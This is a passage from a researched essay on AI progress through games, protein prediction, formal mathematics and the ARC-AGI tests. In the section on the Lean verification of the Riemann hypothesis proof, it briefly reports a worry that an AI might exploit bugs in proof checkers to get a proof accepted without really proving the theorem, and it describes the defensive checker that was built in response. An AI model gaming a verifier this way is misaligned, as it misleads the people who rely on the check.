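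The results in *lmgame-Bench* (2025), a paper presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, show more clearly how far such gains extend. Its developers trained one model on simple versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and another on a simple Tetris:

| Test | Before (%) | After Sokoban (%) | After Tetris (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Sokoban puzzles | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
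| Tetris with one type of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Planning how to stack blocks, shown on a grid | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| Planning how to stack blocks, described in words | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Shopping on a simulated website | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| School mathematics | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Writing database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Sokoban training helped the model a great deal with stacking blocks on a grid, but not with the same kind of problem described in words, so the model may have learned to read grids more than to plan. The mathematics test was too easy to reveal much improvement. The model got worse at database queries, which suggests that game training can also damage other skills. Its gain in online shopping is more encouraging because that task looks nothing like Sokoban, though the score was still low.

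In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (September 2026) made a more direct comparison. They trained one copy of a small model on 100 game tasks, another on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 coding problems. On a varied set of reasoning puzzles, the original model scored 56.0%, the coding copy 59.0%, the mathematics copy 62.3% and the game copy 63.5%.

This is a narrow win for games, and the comparison favoured them. Each game task could generate new situations, while the other copies practised the same 100 problems repeatedly. The mathematics copy did better when answers had to be short. Game training also cut the share of answers that hit the length limit from 23% to 7%, which accounts for part of the improvement. It produced no clear improvement on contest mathematics or real software problems. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained each copy only once, so a repeat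 could easily change the order of the top two.

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports a larger effect on mathematics from training on puzzles. After learning from text, the model trained only on logic puzzles, and the share of very hard mathematics problems that it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. Using only puzzles avoided a flaw in an earlier project, which had mixed mathematics problems into its training and so left the cause of any improvement unclear. Still, the figure overstates how useful the model would be in practice, because a user who gets 32 different answers doesn't know which one is right.

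Together, the experiments show that games can improve some kinds of reasoning in a model that already has broad knowledge, which is more than any Atari network achieved. But the gains are uneven, most of the models were small, and none of the experiments suggests that games could replace text as the source of that knowledge. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) still described the extent of transfer from reinforcement learning as actively debated.

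### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, thinks that learning from human text will be a temporary stage. In April 2025 he and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote "Era of Experience". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, they predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience, which will eventually far exceed the supply of human data. The agents would plan with world models and keep learning for months or years.

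Silver left DeepMind to pursue this at his own London company, Ineffable Intelligence. *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (Exame, 2026) reports that the company had raised $1.1 billion at a $5.1 billion valuation by April 2026, and names AlphaZero as the main model for the project. In September, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reported that it had hired several more DeepMind veterans. The funding shows how much investors trust Silver's record, but it is not evidence that the approach will work.

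His case goes roughly like this:

1. Language models learn from what people have written, so human knowledge limits them.
2. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than AlphaGo after DeepMind stopped giving it human games.
3. A system that learns from its own experience could therefore surpass people in other subjects, including science and technology.

Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* quotes an interview in which David Silver compared human data to a fossil fuel that had provided an incredible shortcut, and self-taught systems to a renewable energy source.

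The first step is open to question because starting with human data doesn't prevent a system from going further. R1-Zero learned from human text and then improved by trial and error. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* notes that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at OpenAI and Anthropic, believe language models can still go a long way.

The argument that game-playing milestones lead to general intelligence is weakest in the move from Go to everything else. AlphaGo Zero had the rules and a definite result for every game, but a system meant to discover new science or better forms of government would have neither. Someone would have to decide what counts as success, and human text is the richest record we have of what people want.

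Every AI system with broad ability so far has relied on human data, but that doesn't prove that future systems will have to. Silver accepts the past importance of human data when he describes it as a shortcut, so the disagreement is about whether another route exists and how long it would take.

More recently, Sutton co-founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his co-founder believe that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its understanding as it goes. If they are right, a general agent can't learn everything it needs in simulation. AlphaZero could practise as fast as its computers could run the games, but an agent that has to wait for a crop to grow or a patient to recover will gain experience much more slowly.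 Human text already contains what people learned from centuries of this slower experience.

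## Bounded projects in protein science and mathematics

A bounded project outside games needs a way to measure success, as the final score does in a game. Biologists had laboratory measurements of proteins, and mathematicians had software that checks proofs. DeepMind worked on both subjects after AlphaGo.

### The protein problem and its blind contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) recounts how Christian Anfinsen showed in 1961 that the sequence of amino acids can determine the shape by itself, so a computer might be able to predict the shape from the sequence. But an average protein has roughly 10³⁰⁰ conceivable shapes, according to Hassabis and Manyika, far too many to try. Measuring one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. *Highly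 accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) reported that biologists had determined the shapes of about 100,000 proteins but knew the sequences of billions.

Since 1994, a contest called CASP has given protein structure prediction fixed rules and a score. Every two years, teams receive the sequences of proteins whose structures nobody has yet published, so they cannot tune their programs to the answers. Independent assessors then compare the teams' predictions with laboratory measurements. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes slow improvement from the mid-1990s to 2016, when programs still failed on difficult proteins.

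DeepMind first entered the competition in 2018 with its program AlphaFold, which made the best prediction for 25 of 43 proteins, while the next-best team managed 3. But its median error was 6.6 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), too large to be much use to experimenters. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms for the protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next-best team's median error was 2.8 ångströms. Rothman reports that almost two-thirds of AlphaFold 2's predictions rivalled the best experimental measurements.

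AlphaFold 2 makes a prediction roughly as follows:

1. It lines up the protein's sequence with those of related proteins. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution. If one becomes larger, for example, a smaller partner may keep the fit. Paired changes are therefore clues to which parts of the chain are close together.
2. A neural network builds up a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. It considers them three at a time, because distances have to be consistent. If A is 4 ångströms from B and B is 4 from C, then A can't be more than 8 from C.
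3. A second part of the network starts with all the amino acids at one point, then moves and rotates each of them into place.
4. The program feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it, and estimates how reliable each part of the structure is.

DeepMind trained the network mainly on structures that biologists had already measured, reducing the difference between its predictions and the real positions of the atoms. DeepMind then used the network to predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new network on these and the measured structures.

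### What AlphaFold 2 took from AlphaGo

Hassabis presents AlphaFold as the first scientific use of AlphaGo's approach. He told Manyika that both programs learn which possibilities are plausible, so they need to consider only a tiny part of an enormous space. This is fair as a loose description, but it would fit a great many machine-learning systems. The components are quite different:

| | AlphaGo | AlphaFold 2 |
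|---|---|---|
| Main training data | Human games, then self-play | Measured structures, then its own most confident predictions |
| What training corrects | Choice of moves and estimates of who will win | Positions of atoms |
| How it reaches an answer | Tree search over possible moves | Repeated refinement of one structure |
| Specialist knowledge in the design | Some features of Go | A great deal of biology and geometry |

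Training on its own predictions slightly resembles self-play, but AlphaFold 2 could judge those predictions only by its own confidence, whereas self-play provides the result of a finished game. AlphaFold 2 also reached high accuracy without this step. DeepMind had built less and less knowledge into its game-playing systems with AlphaZero and MuZero, but it reversed direction with AlphaFold 2, which combined 32 component algorithms, many of them specific to proteins. Marcus, who had argued for building in the right structure, could reasonably count AlphaFold 2 as support.

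AlphaFold 2 inherited neural networks, experience in training them, and some staff from DeepMind's game-playing work. Silver, Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu co-wrote both the 2013 Atari paper and the AlphaFold 2 paper. But John Jumper, who led the project, came from protein physics. He had spent three years at a company that designed special computers for simulating proteins, and then, for his doctorate, worked on machine-learning methods that needed less computing power.

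AlphaGo probably mattered more for the protein-folding project's timing and DeepMind's confidence. Hassabis had first heard about protein folding from friends at university and had kept it in mind. He says DeepMind started the project roughly the day the team returned from Seoul. About six months after the 2018 contest, the team concluded that the first AlphaFold would never be accurate enough and started again. The new system did worse than the old one for six months to a year. A rich company that had just succeeded at Go was well placed to keep funding the work, though the evidence that the Go match influenced the project is mostly Hassabis's recollection.

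Researchers who had not built a Go program could still use DeepMind's ideas. After DeepMind outlined its methods at the 2020 contest, David Baker's protein-design group at the University of Washington produced a system that came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

### A useful project with a narrow result

CASP was much closer to the work biologists wanted done than *Jeopardy!* was to medicine. Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold 2 on 3,144 protein chains that were newer than its training data, and its median error was 1.46 ångströms. Its success in the contest therefore carried over to ordinary use. DeepMind went on to predict structures for all 200 million proteins known to science and released the database for free. More than 3 million researchers now use it, according to Hassabis. He and Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker.

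None of this required AlphaFold 2 to be a step towards AGI. It can't discuss a protein or plan an experiment, and it predicts a protein's final shape without explaining how the protein folds. Rothman compares it to Kepler's laws, which predicted the planets' orbits before Newton explained them. In the RoboCup organisers' terms, Go was a landmark project and predicting protein structure was a grand challenge, whose solution is valuable whether or not it brings general AI closer.

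### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

DeepMind's work on mathematics drew much more on its game programs. Its AlphaProof system writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The user states a theorem, then applies "tactics", small programs that each move the proof forward. After each tactic, Lean lists the goals that remain to be proved. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) treated this as a game. The position is the list of remaining goals, a move is a tactic, and each move subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher.

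Suppose AlphaProof has to show that n² + n is even for every whole number n:

1. Its neural network suggests several tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. One suggestion might be to treat even and odd values of n separately.
2. The search tries the suggestion in Lean, which rejects invalid tactics and otherwise returns the new goals.
3. AlphaProof now has to prove both cases. Usually one successful tactic is enough to make progress, but after a split every part needs a proof, so the search tree has to keep track of the difference.
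4. If the even case needs three more tactics and the odd case five, the position scores −5, the value of its longest branch, and the position before the split scores −6. This scoring encourages the program to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty.
5. The search concentrates on the most promising branches until Lean accepts a complete proof or time runs out.

AlphaProof's network guides its search and then learns from what the search finds, as AlphaZero's does. A Go program can reach any position by playing from an empty board, but mathematics has no such starting point, so AlphaProof needed a supply of problems. DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Many of these statements differed from the original problems, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could learn from proving or disproving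 any of them. AlphaProof also began with much more human knowledge than AlphaZero, having learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics and 300,000 steps from human proofs.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated variations, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on those before returning to the original. It solved 33.2% of past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips. With 12 hours it solved 43.7%, and with the equivalent of 500 days of training on variations per problem, it solved 58.3%. It was far better at number theory (75.7%) than at combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement (20.3%).

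### The Olympiad in 2024 and 2025

The IMO is an annual contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024 AlphaProof attempted the five non-geometry problems, and AlphaGeometry 2 attempted the geometry problem. AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model that suggests extra points and lines with a program that deduces what follows from them. A year later an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Google's general model, attempted that year's problems. The table draws on Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, Hubert and colleagues, and Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025).

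| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Score out of 42 | 28 (silver, one point below gold) | 35 (gold) |
| Time | 19 seconds for geometry, two to three days for each of the others | Within the contest's 4.5-hour limit |
| Problems | Experts translated them into formal language | Official text |
| Proofs | Formal | Ordinary language |

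At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved the hardest problem, which only five students managed. But it already had help from a general model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and for these Gemini supplied hundreds of candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of them.

The seven-point difference between the two years means little by itself, because the problems were different. The changes in time and translation matter much more. In 2025 the system started from the same text as the students and finished within the same time limit. Willison notes that OpenAI's model got the same score and solved the same five problems. The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025) describes both systems as general-purpose reasoning models.

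"General-purpose" needs some qualification, because Google gave its model extra reinforcement learning with theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions, and hints on approaching IMO problems. *Aristotle (2025)* describes a specialised system, built around Lean, that also reached gold standard on the 2025 problems.

Accounts also differ on how Deep Think worked. Hassabis told Manyika that it converted each problem into formal language and kept improving a formal proof until it could be verified, which would make it very similar to AlphaProof. Luong and Lockhart wrote at the time that it worked in ordinary language from start to finish. Their account is more credible because they led the project and presented this as the main difference from 2024.

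By July 2026 the contest was too easy to separate the best systems. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored 42 out of 42, a mark that only seven of the 666 students achieved. An investor who gave the problems to four other systems reported that they all got full marks.

### From contest problems to research

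Hubert and colleagues had warned that research would be a different challenge, because contest problems use a fixed set of concepts, while research mathematicians have to invent new ones. For a while, the results were consistent with this warning. In June 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best model had solved six of ten previously unseen problems but still fell short of top mathematicians.

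That assessment was soon out of date. In August, Anthropic reported that a staff member had asked its model Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that all of these zeros lie on a single line, apart from some that mathematicians already understood. Claude failed to prove this, but it raised the known minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

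On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew the three because of a sign error. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 research problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. About 45% of the papers have computer-checkable proofs, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI also announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. In Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating calls that result "a colossal shock".

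Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some forecasters had expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035.

Alpöge contributed substantially to the work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's argument uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge proposed replacing that technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps near the end and admits that he is not yet an expert in some of them. The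 collaboration therefore doesn't show that Claude could have found the proof from a one-line request.

The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after four checks:

1. The formal statement was the real Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had examined it carefully.
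2. The code compiled without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement and not a similar one.
4. Several separately written checkers accepted every step.

People needed several checkers because AI had also become good at finding faults in them. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that a spike of bugs in Lean's core program and other checkers led some people to worry that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem. He had never seen an AI do this unprompted, but he wrote a checker that comes with a proof of its reliability, and the community used it on Alpöge's files.

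Mathematicians could therefore be sure of the result before they understood it, much as biologists could use AlphaFold's structures without knowing how proteins fold. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) confirmed both the original proof and a shortened version of about 76,000 lines. He also drafted a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language, but it relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

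### What the general models' success means

The same milestone can be much stronger evidence of progress toward general intelligence when one system reaches it than when another does. AlphaProof's silver-standard score was good evidence about formal mathematics, but AlphaProof could do little else. Gemini and Claude can also write software, discuss history and read a contract. Their success shows that a system can match a specialist without giving up breadth, which no milestone in chess or Go had shown.

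It is less clear how much AlphaProof contributed to the general models. Hassabis says that it laid the foundation for DeepMind's most capable models, and Aja Huang, a lead author of the original AlphaGo paper, worked on both AlphaProof and the 2025 Gemini project. AlphaProof probably helped DeepMind, but it wasn't necessary for general models to reach the same standard. In 2024 DeepMind was already testing a promising system that worked in ordinary language, and OpenAI later matched Gemini's score without AlphaProof.

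General models have also taken over some of the formal work. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that an Anthropic research model translated the theorem's proof into Lean in 11 days, with only occasional human guidance. But specialised provers remain strong. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification (2026)* lists two that solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a difficult undergraduate contest. General models also still rely on a proof checker, a narrow program that does one job very reliably. This arrangement is close to Hassabis's proposal for a general system that calls on specialised tools.

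Sceptics can reply that mathematics is unusually easy to check. Lean offers most of what made Go convenient, including a definite result for every attempt. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem almost 90 years old. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg said in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* that the result didn't change his view of what AI can do. A counterexample to this conjecture is a set of polynomials, and machines can test far more sets than people can.

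Blumberg's point works well for a counterexample but not for the Riemann hypothesis, which needed a long argument and new ideas. The 2025 Olympiad models also had no program to check their proofs during the contest. They wrote in ordinary language, and people graded the results. After Claude's partial result in August, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Axios (*AI is changing math*, 2026) that AI could now do interesting research as well as solve specific problems people gave it.

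Still, Riemann had posed the question. Lean can check a proof of a conjecture, but it can't provide a reward for choosing a good question. Riemann's conjecture became important because mathematicians spent more than a century finding out how many other results depended on it.

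## Tests built from unfamiliar games

The people who built AlphaGo, Watson and AlphaProof knew in advance what kind of task their system would face and had years to prepare it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that success under those conditions tells us very little about intelligence. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills that nobody prepared it for. He turned this idea into a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, the latest of which consists of games that the player has never seen.

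### How developers can buy a skill

We take skill at chess as a sign of intelligence because nobody is born knowing the game. A person who plays it very well must have learned it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. Chollet pointed out that this inference depends on how people acquire skills, and it fails for a machine that acquired its skill another way.

Chollet described two ways to "buy" skill for a machine. One is to build in knowledge, as IBM did with Deep Blue, and the other is to add training data. His extreme example of the second is a table that stores a huge number of game situations, each with a good action, and responds to a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough entries, the table could master any video game that can generate unlimited examples. More entries would raise its score but would not make it better at handling situations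 unlike those it had stored. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 were not very different from such a table. OpenAI Five had needed the equivalent of 45,000 years of play to learn a reduced version of Dota 2.

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks. A system gets more credit for a skill if the task is very different from anything it has seen before, and less if it relied on a lot of built-in knowledge or experience. Legg and Hutter's measure, however, gives a program full credit for rewards it earns using knowledge its designers put in.

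The argument, like Bar-Hillel's and Dreyfus's, contains a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that a high score on a known task doesn't show that a system can generalise, as the ring trick that beat KataGo illustrates. Later developments have undermined the strong claim, which is that mastering a task with unlimited data brings general AI no closer. Chollet supported it by noting that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had not been used outside board games, but AlphaProof later built on AlphaZero, and language models learned to handle a wide range of tasks by training on vast amounts of text.

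### The first two ARC-AGI tests

ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of puzzles made of small coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. One rule might be that objects fall as if pulled by gravity. Each puzzle has a different rule, and none requires language or specialist knowledge. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests. The winning entry in a 2020 competition searched through combinations of hand-written operations and solved only about 20% of the puzzles.

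Language models did badly on ARC-AGI until they learned to reason at length. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several steps or rules and take people about five minutes. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on it by July 2026.

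Some of that skill may come from training on huge numbers of similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of them, check the answers with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that something like this happened, by accident or design, because Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the colours that ARC-AGI uses, although nobody had told it the code or named the test. This shows that the model's training included ARC data, as would be expected for a public puzzle set, but not that Google trained it on millions of imitations.

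A much smaller model provides clearer evidence that a narrow system can do well. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, trained only on ARC puzzles. Training it and producing its answers took just over four hours on one GPU. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, but only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Its developers designed it around the structure of the grids, so it is the kind of specialized system that Chollet had warned about and had designed the test to defeat. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that his approach risks measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence, and the small model's success supports that objection.

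### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win, and has to explore, work out the rules, infer the likely goal and plan how to reach it.

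In one game, one key rotates a container and another pours paint. The player has to realise that the small picture in the corner is a target, and that turning the container the right way before dipping it will reproduce the picture.

The designers took several precautions against bought skill:

- The games use only ideas that people pick up very early in life, such as objects, symmetry and gravity, with no letters, numbers or familiar symbols.
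- Each game has to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. As a check, the designers compared a program that solved two of their games with separate solutions to each. If the joint program was less than half as long as the two solutions together, the games were probably too similar.
- Pressing keys at random should not complete a level more than once in 10,000 attempts, though the designers tolerate some luck on the opening level, which serves as a tutorial.
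- Only 25 games are public. Another 55 are for testing commercial models, and a further 55 are for a competition. The hidden games are harder and mostly use different mechanics.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

### How the scoring works

A model scores points on a level only if it completes it:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

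The human figure is roughly the number of actions taken by the median first-time player who finished the level. If that player needed 10 actions and the model needed 100, the score is (10 ÷ 100)² = 0.01, or 1%. A model that needed 20 actions would get 25%. Squaring heavily penalizes blind trial and error. In practice the first model would get nothing, because official runs stop once a model has used about five times the human number of actions, here 50.

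A model that needs fewer actions than the human can score more than 100% on a level, but the *ARC-AGI-3* paper caps each level's score at 115% so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the result. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that matches the human's action count on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores 3/15, or 20%. A game's total can't exceed 100%, and the final score is the average over all games.

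When ARC Prize announced the test, it said that people could solve 100% of the games while the best models scored below 1%. These figures are on different scales, because the 100% means that somebody finished each game, whereas the models' scores also depend on how few actions they used. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in making the human standard look lower, but the point is sound. Even so, 48% is far higher than the models' scores.

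### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.5%, and the best models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. On five-level games, a player who matched people on the first level and then quit would score more than 6%, so the models fell far short of people even on the opening levels.

ARC Prize examined 160 runs by two slightly newer models, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the findings. In the paint game, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out by its fourth action that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan. Models also mistook new games for old ones. Misled by knowledge from its training, GPT-5.5 took one game for Breakout and looked for a ball and paddle that weren't there.

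Some of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 came from its grids. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games that imitate the logic of ARC-AGI-3 games using short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test, cleared every level of all five. The comparison is rough, because some of the logic is spatial and can't be put into text, and clearing a level is easier than clearing it efficiently. But Gemini could discover hidden rules in text, so it was better at learning new games than its official score suggested.

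Scores then rose quickly. The table shows them under the two test setups that ARC Prize now uses. In both, software called a harness passes the screen to the model and carries out the model's actions.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
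| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September figures. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. Paktechstan's *ARC Prize 2026* gives GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the standard setup and both December results. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup in November.

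GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that it wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of play and plan its moves. Opus 4.7 had failed to combine its observations like this in the paint game a few months earlier.

### What the two harnesses do

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes largely from differences in memory. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the earlier conversation when it gets too long, a step called compaction.

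OpenAI had argued for this in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The official setup at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving it with its past moves and some brief notes. The setup also deleted the oldest parts of the record once it passed 175,000 characters, enough for at most about 40 screens of 4,096 cells each. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

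ARC Prize had good reason to keep its harness plain. Before the launch, it had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. A team at Duke University wrote one that let a model search its own history with Python code. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game that was not among the three. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

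The 97.1% came from a game the researchers hadn't used, so the *ARC-AGI-3* paper goes too far in taking these results as clear evidence that success with a specially built harness doesn't carry over to unseen games. The results show that the benefit was very uneven. They also show that the model could read the grids well enough to play, so its 0% without help can't have been simply a failure to see the screen. Searching a complete history did turn out to be useful. According to Paktechstan, Alexis Fox, who had worked on the Duke harness, and co-authors won first place in December for a paper on this approach.

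### Which score counts

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, argues for the lower number. The most striking evidence is that GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning set to "none", 34 points above its score on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The article also criticises the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the earlier model's 7.8%, because the two figures came from different setups.

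That criticism is right, but the headline is wrong, because the newer model was far better in either setup. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. With reasoning kept and compaction on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the harder hidden ones. The adapter contained no knowledge of the games, so Astra could learn about them only by playing.

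Chollet set a sensible rule for what testers may use. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that this could make comparisons between companies less even, but thought it acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

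The adapter score is the better measure of whether AI can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as people do, because the human testers could remember their earlier thinking and would have done much worse if they had forgotten it after every move. The standard score is more useful for comparing models, and it also reflects how well a model selects what to write down. However, the conditions may not have been equal for all models. The Decoder notes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface without features that Anthropic's already had.

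### What a perfect score proves

When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this when Astra almost got one. It calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation and a step change in what the best models can do. But the games are small, with deterministic rules and definite goals, whereas the real world is complex and open-ended. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and no set of 55 grid games could establish that a system has this ability.

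The test also leaves out part of Chollet's own definition, which was meant to account for everything a system had learned beforehand. The score counts only the actions taken in the new game, so it does not penalize a model for training on trillions of words, or for practicing on a million imitations of the test games. ARC Prize relies on hidden, unfamiliar games to make such practice less useful. When Claude Opus 5's score jumped to 30.2%, ARC Prize credited strong logical reasoning. The Decoder thought targeted training data and reinforcement learning were also plausible causes, and Anthropic had not explained the gain.

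Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a specialised system that scored 72.56% without internet access. That is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, though on a different set of hidden games. As with the Mathematical Olympiad, the same score is better evidence of generality when a general model achieves it.

A system that uses actions efficiently can still be expensive to run. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which comes to about $20 per game at most.

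The test nevertheless showed something that earlier game projects had not, which is that a model could learn unfamiliar games while playing each of them for the first time, as GPT-6 Astra did. AlphaZero needed millions of practice games, and the Atari networks often failed when a game was slightly altered. In March the *ARC-AGI-3* paper described current models as limited to domains in which they had extensive knowledge and exact feedback, but by September that description no longer fit how the best model played these games.

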